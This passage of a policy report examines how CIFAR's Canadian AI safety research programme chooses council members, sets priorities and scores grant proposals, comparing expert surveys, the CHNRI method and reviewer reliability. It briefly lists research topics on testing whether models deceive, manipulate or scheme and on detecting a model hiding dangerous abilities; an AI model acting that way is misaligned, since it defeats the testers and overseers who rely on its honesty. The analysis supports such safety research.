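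Of these bodies, the CIFAR council has the most direct role in funding decisions because its members score proposals. The Alignment Project's advisers guide a fund, but the AI Security Institute says expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals in the fund's first round.

| Body | Main route to a seat | Size | Role in awarding grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR council | Post, appointment by CIFAR and open call | 11 | Scores proposals and advises CIFAR |
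| International AI Safety Report panel | Nomination by governments and international bodies | 33 places | None |
| UN scientific panel | Open call, then appointment by the General Assembly | 40 | None |
| EU scientific panel | Selection by the European Commission | Up to 60 | None |
| Alignment Project advisers | Invitation | 7 | Guide the fund's direction |
| Canada's National Council on AI | Chosen by the prime minister | 13 | None |
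| US federal advisory committees | Varies by agency | Varies | Advice only, unless a law or the president provides otherwise |

These differences limit what CIFAR can copy. A panel that summarises evidence needs many countries and disciplines to accept its summary, while a council that scores proposals needs members who understand the methods and have no stake in the result. Even a perfectly representative council could score proposals badly if its members lacked that expertise or independence.

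### Speaking for an employer or for oneself

Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist in Madras, sits on two of these bodies. He is India's nominee on the International AI Safety Report's panel, so India's government could fairly expect him to pass on its concerns there. It has no such claim on him at the UN panel, where he serves in a personal capacity.

US agencies class many outside members of advisory committees as either representatives or "special government employees". Representatives speak for a group with a stake in the matter, such as an industry or a union. They are expected to be partial, so the main federal conflict-of-interest law does not apply to them. Special government employees give independent judgement, must disclose their financial interests, and can be prosecuted for taking part in a matter that affects those interests.

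CIFAR described its council as a mix of experts and representatives but did not publicly say which of the eleven members are which. It is therefore unclear whether Pandya, for instance, may argue for Vector's interests or must set them aside.

Much of the case for representatives draws on the experience of international bodies. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments are more likely to accept an assessment they helped to write, but that they also slow it down and may weaken it. Its main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A full assessment cycle takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the panel of understating climate impacts for the sake of compromise.

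One way round this is to put representatives and experts in separate bodies. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) responded to an early UN draft that would have had 40 elected advisers serving in a personal capacity alongside a committee of 20 experts. They wanted the 40 seats to belong to member states instead. Fifteen to twenty independent experts would write the annual report, and the states could change its wording only with a two-thirds majority, though any state could add a dissenting footnote. The expert committee would exclude anyone currently employed by a government or a company, or earning significant consulting fees from one, but former employees could join. Companies would advise through a council of their own.

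The General Assembly chose a single panel of individuals instead of that split, but the reasoning behind the split applies quite well to a funder. Choosing priorities depends partly on knowing what governments need and what other laboratories are already doing, and representatives are well placed to know this. Martin can tell the CIFAR council that the National Research Council has already started a project, which could save CIFAR from paying for the same work. Representatives are less suited to scoring proposals. An institute's vice-president has no special insight into whether an experiment will work, and may have a stake in who gets the money, since both Mila and Vector have won funding from the programme.

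CIFAR would do better to let all eleven members debate priorities but leave the scoring to outside reviewers and the members who serve as individuals. Some loyalties would remain, because five of the six professors also belong to one of the institutes, and a professor at Mila who formally speaks only for herself still works alongside applicants. The strongest argument for representatives at the UN is legitimacy, which matters less in a grants programme. A climate assessment achieves little if governments reject it, but a researcher can finish a good study of voice cloning without a ministry endorsing the grant.

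### Size, terms and the chair

Small councils work faster, but one group can dominate them more easily. In an hour-long meeting with equal speaking time, eleven members would have about five and a half minutes each, and 40 members would have 90 seconds. Larger bodies therefore tend to divide the work. Morse and colleagues wanted four working groups of 15 to 20 experts under the UN panel, each of which could include up to three people with industry ties.

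Eleven members is a sensible number for monthly calls, but recusals could leave too few to judge a proposal well. If the CIFAR council decided by simple majority, six votes would be enough, and the three institutes, Vector, Mila and Amii, together have eight. CIFAR wants a national research community, which encourages researchers from the three institutes to apply together. If they did, and every member withdrew whenever their own institute was involved, only Lécuyer, Strome and Martin would remain, of whom one is a professor, one works for the funder and one works for the government. CIFAR could avoid this by appointing more people from outside the institutes or by writing a narrower recusal rule, though close colleagues of the applicants might then still score their proposal.

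CIFAR gave no term length in its open call or its announcement of the members. Term limits bring in people who know about newer problems, which matters in a field that changes this fast, and they stop a few members from becoming the people every applicant has to please. But a council of eleven with three-year terms needs three or four new members a year, and Canada has a limited number of AI safety specialists who are neither applying for the money nor already advising someone else. Frequent turnover can also shift influence to the funder's staff when only they remember why the council rejected an idea two years earlier.

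Term limits usually don't apply to institutional members, who keep their seats for as long as they hold their posts. A limit that applied only to members at large would therefore remove the outsiders first. To avoid that, CIFAR could limit how long any one person serves and ask each institute to send someone else when that person's time is up.

The choice of chair can matter more than any of this. A chair sets the agenda, decides who speaks first and sums up what the members appear to have agreed. The UK government commissioned Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report and, as Pouget and colleagues noted, gave the chair full editorial control. Thirty countries could comment, and the procedures in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice allow the report to record dissent. Ireland's representative objected that the interim version was too negative in tone.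 The objection appeared in print, but Bengio still decided the tone.

Two chairs can check each other. The early UN draft called for one from a developed country and one from a developing country. CIFAR instead pairs Papernot, a computer security specialist from Toronto, with a legal scholar from Montreal. Papernot also has an appointment in Toronto's law faculty, so the two should be able to follow each other's arguments. Their combined expertise suits a programme that funds both technical and sociotechnical work.

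At CIFAR, the same two people provide the programme's scientific leadership and chair the council that advises on it. This lets them act on advice quickly. The drawback is that a member who thinks the programme has taken a wrong turn must say so in a meeting run by the people who set its direction. CIFAR could ask a member at large to chair the council's annual review of the programme.

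## How research priorities are chosen

CIFAR had a guide to its research priorities before its council had any members. In the November 2024 programme announcement, Brooks called the International AI Safety Report the "initial roadmap" for the programme's areas of research.

The report describes risks without ranking them as research priorities. It is meant to inform policymakers and makes no specific recommendations. According to *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech’s risks* (Hemmadi, 2025), the January 2025 edition has 298 pages and covers subjects as different as cyberattacks, biased decisions, artists' rights and job losses. Almost any AI safety project could cite some part of it. CIFAR could ignore any topic in the report but could not add one, because Bengio had the final say over the text.

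CIFAR also had almost no time to use the finished report, which came out on 29 January 2025, the day before CIFAR began taking applications for its first grants. It must have based the grant topics on the interim report of May 2024, drafts, or what the co-directors already knew. Hemmadi lists the topics as identifying AI-generated content, training models on machine-made data, and privacy in uses such as health care.

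### What the co-directors and the ministry decided

In a webinar that February, reported by Research Money, Papernot and Régis said the programme would start with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, privacy and bias. It would leave for later the possibility that AI far more intelligent than people could threaten human survival. It would not fund research on AI's environmental effects, such as energy use, to make the best use of its money and keep the focus on safety.

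The co-directors removed environmental risks even though the International AI Safety Report, their own roadmap, has a section on them. That is defensible, since energy researchers can apply to other funders and C$27 million does not fund much research. Postponing research on human survival is harder to reconcile with the programme page, where CIFAR promises work on "both short- and long-term risks" of the most advanced systems. The delay seems to have been short. By January 2026 Davidson counted the loss of human control over AI among the programme's concerns, and CIFAR funded four alignment projects a month later.

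The co-directors may have consulted the council about these limits, but the council had first met only weeks earlier and the first call was already open. A member who disagreed could at best change the next call. Régis also said the programme would choose questions relevant to what was happening in industry, which gives companies some influence over the topics without a seat on the council.

The industry ministry (ISED) controls a separate list of priority areas for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the AI minister, lists three for 2025–26: assessing the risks of AI systems, studying how the systems work and interact with the real world, and developing techniques to make them safer. These areas seem broad enough to cover almost any AI safety project.

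CIFAR's October 2025 call named five priority areas for the institute. Three of them roughly match the ministry's, and the other two are alignment and synthetic content. Synthetic content had appeared in an earlier briefing, the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*.

Both of these extra areas, synthetic content and alignment, match commitments Canada has made to other governments. Canada and Australia jointly lead research on synthetic content in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes from ten jurisdictions. CIFAR's call links to the network's research agenda on the subject (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). Canada had already joined the UK-led Alignment Project as a co-funder. A topic can apparently become a Canadian priority through diplomacy, without the council proposing it.

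### The October 2025 call

Below the five areas, CIFAR listed twenty topics in four groups: governance and public engagement, risk and foresight, ethics and value alignment, and synthetic content. Applicants could study, for example, lessons from the history of nuclear power or aviation, what alignment means in different cultures, or how to stop people from using synthetic content for fraud. CIFAR also welcomed "innovative topics not explicitly addressed here", but each proposal had to explain how it addressed the institute's priority areas, so new topics had to fit within them.

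The eligibility rules probably excluded more projects than the topics did. The lead researcher had to hold a post at a Canadian university and be an expert in the social sciences or humanities. A computer scientist with a purely technical idea could take part only by joining someone else's project.

The eight winning projects cover far fewer topics than the twenty entries in the call. Judging by Davidson's published summaries, three of the projects concern AI's influence on political beliefs or public debate. None seems to be mainly about international oversight, historical comparisons or ways of labelling AI-generated content, although the call asked about all three. One project deals with Indigenous communities' control over AI and data, which none of the twenty entries mentioned, so the invitation to propose other topics was genuine. Davidson did not report what the rejected applicants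 had proposed, so outsiders cannot tell whether researchers ignored the missing questions or wrote weaker proposals about them.

CIFAR gave applicants much less choice in its 2026 call for Solution Networks, which are larger grants to teams. Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2026) lists the rules. A team had to work either on the risks of synthetic content or on AI safety in the Global South, meaning developing countries. CIFAR would not consider proposals that offered only technical solutions or mainly aimed to advance an academic field. Every team also needed a member from Amii, Mila or Vector.

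A co-funder may have helped to put the Global South on that list. *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) introduced the first two networks, one to protect courts from synthetic evidence and one to reduce AI systems' bias against dialects. The International Development Research Centre, a Canadian government body that funds research in developing countries, helped pay for the dialect project. Each network receives C$700,000 over two years. At that rate, three new networks would receive C$2.1 million in total, about twice what the eight sociotechnical projects share, so the narrower call would award more money.

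### Agendas from staff and from a conference

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute wrote the research agenda for the Alignment Project, a UK-led fund. They sorted the questions by discipline so that a statistician, for example, could find something to work on, and deliberately chose areas that they thought AI safety researchers underrated. CIFAR's four alignment projects took their topics from this agenda. CIFAR (2026) gave each project C$165,000 for a first year as part of the fund, and the researchers draw on game theory, statistics and physics.

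The staff acknowledged that the result covers some areas in much more detail than others. They said this mostly reflects what their own teams and collaborators had worked on, not how important each area is. Many of the alignment questions concern scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. One method is debate, in which AI models criticise each other's reasoning and a human judges the arguments. The staff also accepted proposals on other questions and pointed applicants to lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

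A small expert team can write a specific agenda quickly and revise it as the field changes. But researchers find it easier to answer a detailed question than a vague one, so the staff's past work probably influenced what people proposed, despite the disclaimer. The UK AI Security Institute also offers funded researchers help from its alignment team in shaping their projects, so the same people continue to influence the research after the call for proposals. An outsider who wanted to remove debate from the agenda as a research topic would have had to persuade that team.

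A conference gives more people a say in choosing priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) began as a draft by a committee of eight, who drew on the International AI Safety Report and on agendas from the UK institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and others. More than 100 participants from 11 countries commented in writing and at a meeting on 26 April 2025, and the drafters kept what they took to be points of broad agreement. Two members of the CIFAR council, Rabbany and Prud'homme, were among the contributors.

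Bengio and colleagues updated the 2025 text for the 2026 edition. All eight members of the original committee sat on the new 14-member steering committee, and participants came from 13 countries. The main change was to make societal resilience, or preparing society for failures and misuse, a separate area instead of a short part of the area on control. They said they made this change because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Updating an existing text probably makes it easier to add a topic than to remove one, because a participant who wants a topic cut has to argue with the people who work on it.

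Neither edition ranks its topics. The 2026 edition identifies urgent research in seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, but a funder with money for six projects would still have to choose among dozens of directions. It is more useful to funders where the experts say that research is not the main obstacle. For child sexual abuse material and other image-based abuse, they judged the science comparatively mature and thought that getting safeguards standardised and adopted was harder. A funder could reasonably conclude that a research grant would do more good elsewhere.

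These agendas share sources and people, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent agendas would be. The Singapore drafters used the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio has a role in both of these and in the Alignment Project. If CIFAR found the same topic in all three, it would partly be counting the same opinion more than once.

### A survey of experts

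The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, tried to produce the ranking that these agendas lack. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas in 20 categories. The team invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had published notable papers in those areas, and 53 of them (about 10%) rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025.

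Respondents chose the categories they knew, then rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement on importance was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or US$10 billion in damage). The statement on tractability was that an extra US$10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. The table gives the top five areas and the bottom three.

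| Rank | Area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models deceive or manipulate people, scheme, or know their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
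| 4 | Automated tools that track what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 74 | Why models with excess capacity still learn well | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | How training algorithms bias what a model learns | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training reduces a model's errors | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

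Practical tests and monitoring scored well in the survey, and the theory of deep learning scored poorly. The survey usefully rated importance and tractability separately. Respondents gave access control, which protects a model from theft, 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. They evidently thought it was vital but too hard for a budget of US$10 million. A funder that gives C$70,000 a year should probably leave it to funders with larger budgets.

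The ranking is fragile. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, its promise score would have dropped to about 18.4 and the area would have ranked sixth.

O'Brien and colleagues also left out 29 areas that had too few ratings, including every area in the categories of fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. The missing scores don't mean that respondents considered these areas unimportant, but they make the survey less useful to CIFAR, which had chosen to begin with risks such as bias and loss of privacy. The survey never covered governance or sociotechnical research, so it has little relevance to the October call. Of the 43 respondents who described themselves, 84% worked in machine learning or computer science, and only one was mainly affiliated with a government.

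Debate, the UK staff's favoured subject, ranked 32nd of 76 areas. This does not show that the staff were wrong, because they had set out to find underrated areas. One would expect a middling rank whether they were right or had overrated their own work.

### The CHNRI method

Researchers in global health use a more formal procedure, which the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) designed to set priorities for research on children's health. *Ideometrics* (2025) counts more than 200 published exercises that used it. Experts judge the research questions, and a wider group of stakeholders, such as patients, health workers and officials, judges which criteria matter most. Most agendas don't separate these two judgements.

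Researchers first propose questions. Experts then score each question independently on fixed criteria, usually five:

- answerability: whether a study could answer the question ethically
- effectiveness: whether the resulting treatment or measure would work
- deliverability: whether it could reach the people who need it
- disease reduction: how much illness it could prevent
- equity: whether it would help disadvantaged people

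In *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Pneumonia by 2015* (Rudan, El Arifeen and colleagues, 2011), experts answered 15 short questions about each proposed study. A yes counted as 1, a no as 0 and an undecided answer as 0.5, and the organisers ignored blanks. A study's score on each criterion was the average of the answers for that criterion.

Stakeholders rank the five criteria from 1 (most important) to 5. If they valued all five equally, each would have an average rank of 3, so the weight of a criterion is 3 divided by its average rank. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Yoshida, Wazny and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a criterion with an average rank of 2.47. Its weight is 3 / 2.47 = 1.21, so it counts 21% more than it would if stakeholders valued all five equally.

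The priority score is the weighted average of the five scores:

priority score = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ + *w*₄*s*₄ + *w*₅*s*₅) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + *w*₄ + *w*₅)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₅ are the experts' scores on the five criteria and *w*₁ to *w*₅ are the stakeholders' weights. The agreement score is

agreement score = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*₁₅) / 15

where each *a* is the share of experts who gave the most common answer to one of the 15 short questions. If eight experts out of ten say yes to a question, its *a* is 0.8. A high agreement score says nothing about merit, since experts can also agree that a study would be a waste of money.

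Suppose a funder of AI safety research compares two questions. One is how testers can tell when an AI model is hiding dangerous abilities, and the other is which warnings help older people recognise a cloned voice. The funder uses harm reduction in place of disease reduction.

| Criterion | Experts' score for A | Experts' score for B | Stakeholders' average rank | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | 0.70 | 0.80 | 3.75 | 0.80 |
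| Effectiveness | 0.70 | 0.65 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Deliverability | 0.65 | 0.70 | 2.50 | 1.20 |
| Harm reduction | 0.95 | 0.45 | 3.75 | 0.80 |
| Equity | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| **Priority score, equal weights** | **0.70** | **0.68** | | |
| **Priority score, stakeholders' weights** | **0.67** | **0.70** | | |

With equal weights, A beats B by 0.70 to 0.68. The stakeholders care most about equity, where B is much stronger. With their weights, A scores 3.55 / 5.30 = 0.67 and B scores 3.69 / 5.30 = 0.70, so B wins even though the experts' answers are the same. Stakeholders may also set a minimum score, called a threshold, on one criterion. A threshold of 0.50 on harm reduction would eliminate B, whatever its total.

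Yoshida and colleagues reviewed 50 priority-setting exercises from 2007 to 2016 and found that 38 had not involved stakeholders at all. Where stakeholders did set weights, questions moved only a few places in the ranking. In a South African exercise on child health, equity got 30% extra weight, but the top 20 questions stayed the same. Thresholds were usually only 25% to 30%, so almost every question passed.

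The weights matter in the invented example because A and B start almost level and have opposite strengths. If experts who like a question tend to score it highly on every criterion, the weights will have little effect on the ranking. Yoshida and colleagues thought it too early to conclude that stakeholders make no difference, since the groups were small (20 to 70 people) and often included researchers. They suggested 500 to 1,000 people for a national exercise, which is a large group to organise for a programme that funds eight projects.

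### Do experts favour their own field?

All of these methods rely on experts who may gain from the result. A specialist in AI deception is a good judge of research on deception, but is also likely to apply for the funding. *Setting research priorities to achieve long-term health targets in Iran* gives the usual defence of CHNRI, which is that experts propose and score questions independently, and this limits any individual's influence on the group.

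Independent scoring prevents one confident person from swaying a meeting, but it does not remove a preference that many scorers share. If a share *p* of the scorers work on a subject and each adds *b* to its score, the average rises by *p* × *b*. With 4 specialists among 40 scorers, each adding 0.3, the rise is 0.03, which would be enough to put B ahead of A in the example with equal weights. With 20 specialists, the rise is 0.15. On a council of eleven, a single specialist who adds 0.3 has almost the same effect as four on a panel of 40. A large and varied panel therefore protects against favouritism better than independent scoring alone.

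O'Brien and colleagues asked people to rate only fields they knew, reasoning that any bias would then be about the same for every field. This works only if specialists in different fields favor their own fields equally, which the researchers could not check because the survey was anonymous.

Their results contain some indirect evidence against a strong bias towards the raters' own fields. The people who chose deep learning theory as a field they knew gave two of its areas an average of 2 out of 5 for importance. Those who rated access control said that US$10 million would achieve little, even though a more favourable answer might have helped the area attract funding. The 12 people who rated the design of provably safe AI systems disagreed with one another more than the raters of any other area did.

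The results for multi-agent research, which studies how AI systems interact with each other, are more suspect. Every area in that category finished in the top 30, but none had more than seven raters, all of whom had picked the category themselves. Their enthusiasm for the field may have raised their ratings, or they may have been right, since companies now run AI agents in large teams.

This evidence suggests that experts do not simply vote for their own subject, but the numbers are far too small to show how much they favour it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking respondents for their specialities next time. A funder could then compare specialists' ratings with those of researchers in neighbouring fields, who know enough to judge but have less to gain.

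### What a broad agenda leaves to the scorers

A list of priorities determines what a funder supports only if it excludes something. CIFAR's October list had five broad areas and twenty entries, and it invited applicants to go beyond them. CIFAR expected to fund up to six projects. If 60 proposals had arrived and all of them had fitted the list, the scorers would have had to reject at least 54 on other grounds. Something similar must have happened at the Alignment Project, which received more than ten applications for every grant and whose agenda also allowed other topics.

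When a council has not decided which topics matter most, the scorers' own views become its priorities. A scorer who thinks political persuasion is the most urgent danger will see more potential effect on society in a study of chatbots and voters than in one on voice-cloning fraud. A sociologist who proposed the fraud study could meet every condition of the call and still lose for that reason. She would never find out why, because nobody would have recorded a decision that elections matter more than fraud.

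Councils still have good reasons to keep a call broad. A narrow list of questions can be out of date before the awards, and researchers may have better ideas than the people who write calls. CIFAR would not have funded the project on Indigenous governance if it had accepted only the questions it had listed. But a broad call also lets a council put off its disagreements about priorities until it scores proposals. By then, applicants have spent up to six weeks on proposals that may never have had a chance.

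CIFAR could keep the broad scope and still set some priorities in advance. For example, it could have reserved four of the eight awards, one for the best proposal in each group, and left the other four open. CIFAR would then sometimes have to fund a weaker proposal on a neglected question over a stronger one on a popular question. A simpler step would be to publish how many proposals and awards fell into each group, which would at least show whether the scorers had favoured some subjects over others.

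## How proposals become grants

In CIFAR's October 2025 call, council members and outside experts scored each proposal on five criteria. CIFAR gave the most weight to potential impact on society and the least to the mix of disciplines on the team.

Suppose reviewers score proposals from 0 to 10. In Proposal A, a distinguished philosopher working alone wants to define what honesty means for an AI system. Proposal B is the sociologist's study of voice-cloning fraud, with a computer scientist as her partner.

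| Criterion | Weight | A's score | B's score | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality and significance | 25% | 9 | 7 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Societal impact | 35% | 6 | 9 | 2.10 | 3.15 |
| Applicants' excellence | 15% | 9 | 6 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Feasibility | 15% | 8 | 7 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Multidisciplinarity | 10% | 4 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **7.30** | **7.65** |

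B wins, but if CIFAR swapped the weights of impact and excellence, A would win by 7.90 to 7.05 with the same reviewer scores. With the other three weights fixed, B stays ahead as long as impact counts for more than about 29%.

CIFAR's weighting therefore helps less famous researchers with useful ideas. It also gives the most weight to the criterion that is hardest to judge. Reviewers can check excellence against a CV, but they have to guess whether banks or police forces will use a study of cloned voices.

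A criterion's influence on the ranking depends on both its published weight and how much its scores vary between proposals. If impact scores typically vary by 0.5 points and originality scores by 1.5, impact moves the total by 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.18 and originality by 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.38. Originality would then matter about twice as much as impact, despite its lower weight. This could easily happen in a call where every applicant promises the same benefit, such as protecting democracy, because reviewers may then give similar impact scores.

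CIFAR's call does not state the scoring scale, how many people read each proposal, or how their scores are combined. If two proposals were equally good but one went to reviewers who mark everything half a point lower, the other would win. A funder can correct for this by subtracting each reviewer's average from their scores, or by having the same people read everything.

A weighted total lets a proposal make up for a weakness. Michael Inzlicht of the University of Toronto is the only researcher named on one of the eight winning projects that Davidson listed, which asks whether AI systems' displays of empathy mislead patients. The lack of a partner from another discipline evidently did not rule him out.

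CIFAR announced the eight projects three days before the deadline for starting them, though the winners presumably heard earlier.

### The Alignment Project's two stages

The UK AI Security Institute asked for less work at the start than CIFAR, which required a full proposal from every applicant. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants began with an expression of interest of up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget, with links to earlier research. Only those on the shortlist wrote a full proposal, which spared most unsuccessful applicants a lot of effort.

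The institute judged applications on five criteria:

- relevance: whether the project addresses a clear problem in alignment
- feasibility: whether the method is realistic for the time and money
- innovation: whether it goes beyond small improvements to existing work
- actionability: whether it will produce something that developers, regulators or other researchers can use
- capacity: whether the team and budget are likely to deliver

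An application had to pass all five criteria, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Under such a rule, excelling on one criterion can't make up for failing another. If CIFAR required at least 5 out of 10 on every criterion, it would reject proposal A, which scored 4 for multidisciplinarity.

A pass rule suits requirements such as feasibility, because an original project has no value if nobody can carry it out. It helps less in choosing among the many applications that pass. When someone at an information session asked which criterion was most decisive, the institute replied that it evaluated applications "holistically". So reviewers made the trade-offs themselves, without published weights. That gives them room for good judgement, but applicants cannot check the result the way anyone with CIFAR's scores could check a total.

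The institute assigned each shortlisted proposal a research sponsor, an expert who worked with the applicant. Over three or four weeks, the sponsor advised on the method, risks and budget and checked the proposal before the applicant submitted it. This help is especially useful to people new to the field, such as economists who have a good idea but know little about what alignment researchers have already tried.

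Sponsors could not sit on the final panel because the institute wanted to avoid "advocacy bias". This was a reasonable concern, since sponsors who have spent a month improving a proposal are likely to favour it. A separate panel of assessors reviewed the full proposals and made recommendations, and a "Selection Board Panel" made the decisions. In its later account, the institute refers to expert reviewers and a "moderation board", which are probably the same two groups.

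The separation came late in the process, however, because sponsors also judged the quality of the expressions of interest. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About 13% of applicants passed the first stage, and 59% of those won a grant. Roughly 94% of all rejections therefore happened before the independent panel reviewed any proposals. The panel could reject shortlisted proposals but not reconsider applications that the sponsors had turned down.

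The first stage also had a tight timetable. Applications closed at the end of 10 September 2025, and the institute planned to announce the shortlist on 17 September. If two people had read each application for 20 minutes apiece, 800 applications would have taken about 530 hours, enough to occupy 13 people full time for five working days. The institute may not have expected so many applications, and it has not published when it finished the shortlist.

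Final decisions were due between 5 and 19 November. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the grants on 19 February 2026, three months after that window closed. The announcement coincided with an international AI summit in India, so ministers may have told the winners earlier and delayed the public announcement until the summit. The institute then shelved the second round, so there is no revised procedure to compare with the first.

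### Several funders, several standards

Each funder in the Alignment Project may also score applications by its own criteria. A proposal that does not interest one funder may therefore appeal to another, but applicants cannot know in advance which standards will apply.

CIFAR paid for four Canadian projects in this way, each with a possible second year. CIFAR described the projects but not how it chose them, so it is unclear whether its council scored them or relied on the British reviews. OpenAI, by contrast, said its grant would pay for more projects without influencing how the fund selects them.

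Successful applicants must sign a funding agreement, normally within two weeks, before the project can start. The institute pays monthly in arrears, after reports on agreed milestones. A university can cover a researcher's salary while it waits for payment, but a small charity may struggle to do so. The institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends.

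The institute gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, so a researcher who hoped to try again could not tell whether the idea was irrelevant, impractical or just unlucky. Explaining 700 rejections would have taken a lot of time, but reviewers had to judge all five criteria anyway, so telling each applicant which ones the application had failed would have added little work.

### How much reviewers agree

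Scores are useful only if they depend more on the proposals than on who read them. Researchers measure this with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. Reliability is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when two scores for the same proposal are no more alike than scores for two different proposals.

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, with 43 experienced reviewers and 25 real applications. The reliability of the reviewers' ratings was about 0, and the outcome for an application seemed to depend more on its reviewers than on its content. But all 25 applications had eventually won funding, some of them after revision, so the sample included no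 bad applications for reviewers to agree about.

Reviewers seem better at recognising weak proposals than at choosing among strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of cases for poorer applications, but in only 33–35% for the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. If the same holds for AI safety, the Alignment Project's reviewers could probably identify hopeless applications quite well, but would have found it much harder to choose 60 of the best 101.

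Studies of other funders have found more agreement among reviewers than Pier and colleagues did. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.37 in nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 in six research areas at the Austrian Science Fund. These figures are for the average of several reviewers' ratings, so a single reviewer's reliability would be lower.

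*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among the experts who assessed proposals for EU research fellowships and training. Usually three experts read each proposal, and their scores were already close before they met to discuss it. This may partly be a result of treating close scores as agreement. If every expert gives every proposal between 85 and 95 out of 100, their scores will be close even if they disagree completely about which proposal is best.

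Choosing reviewers more carefully would probably not solve the problem of disagreement between them. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to test whether disagreement depended on factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other. Several factors had a statistically detectable effect, but most of the effects were small.

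The *Registered report protocol* for the Norwegian study points out that some disagreement is useful because no reviewer knows a whole field. On the CIFAR council, a law professor might see that a proposal misunderstands privacy law while a computer scientist admires its method. Averaging the scores hides this disagreement, since a 9 and a 3 give the same result as two 6s, although the first pair calls for a discussion and the second probably doesn't.

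### What more reviewers buy

The simplest remedy is to ask more people. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* reviewers:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The formula assumes the reviewers are equally good and make independent errors, which partly cancel out. With *r* = 0.2, the result for three reviewers is 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.43.

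| Reviewers per proposal | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.80 |

The value of 0.2 is assumed, but it is not extreme. If the American and Austrian figures were averages of three reviewers, applying the formula in reverse would give a value between 0.07 and 0.29 for a single reviewer.

These numbers make B's win over A look much less secure. Suppose individual reviewers' totals typically vary by 1.5 points and their errors follow a bell curve. If three reviewers read each proposal, a lead of 0.35 points gives B about a 58% chance of really being better by CIFAR's criteria. With ten reviewers and the same lead, the chance is 69%.

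Having ten reviewers for each proposal takes a lot of time. If CIFAR received 60 proposals and its eleven council members did all the reviewing, three reviews of each proposal would mean 180 reviews, or about 16 per member. Ten reviews of each would mean 600, or about 55 per member. At two hours a review, that is more than 100 hours for a role that pays a small honorarium. Each additional reviewer also adds less information than the one before. A funder would do better to use the extra reviews on proposals near the cut-off, because another opinion is unlikely to change the decision on a hopeless or outstanding one.

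Panel discussion is not a substitute for more reviewers. The Marie Curie paper cites studies in which panel meetings brought members' scores closer together without making the final score more reliable. Members may converge on the right score or on the opinion of whoever spoke first.

### Whether good scores lead to good research

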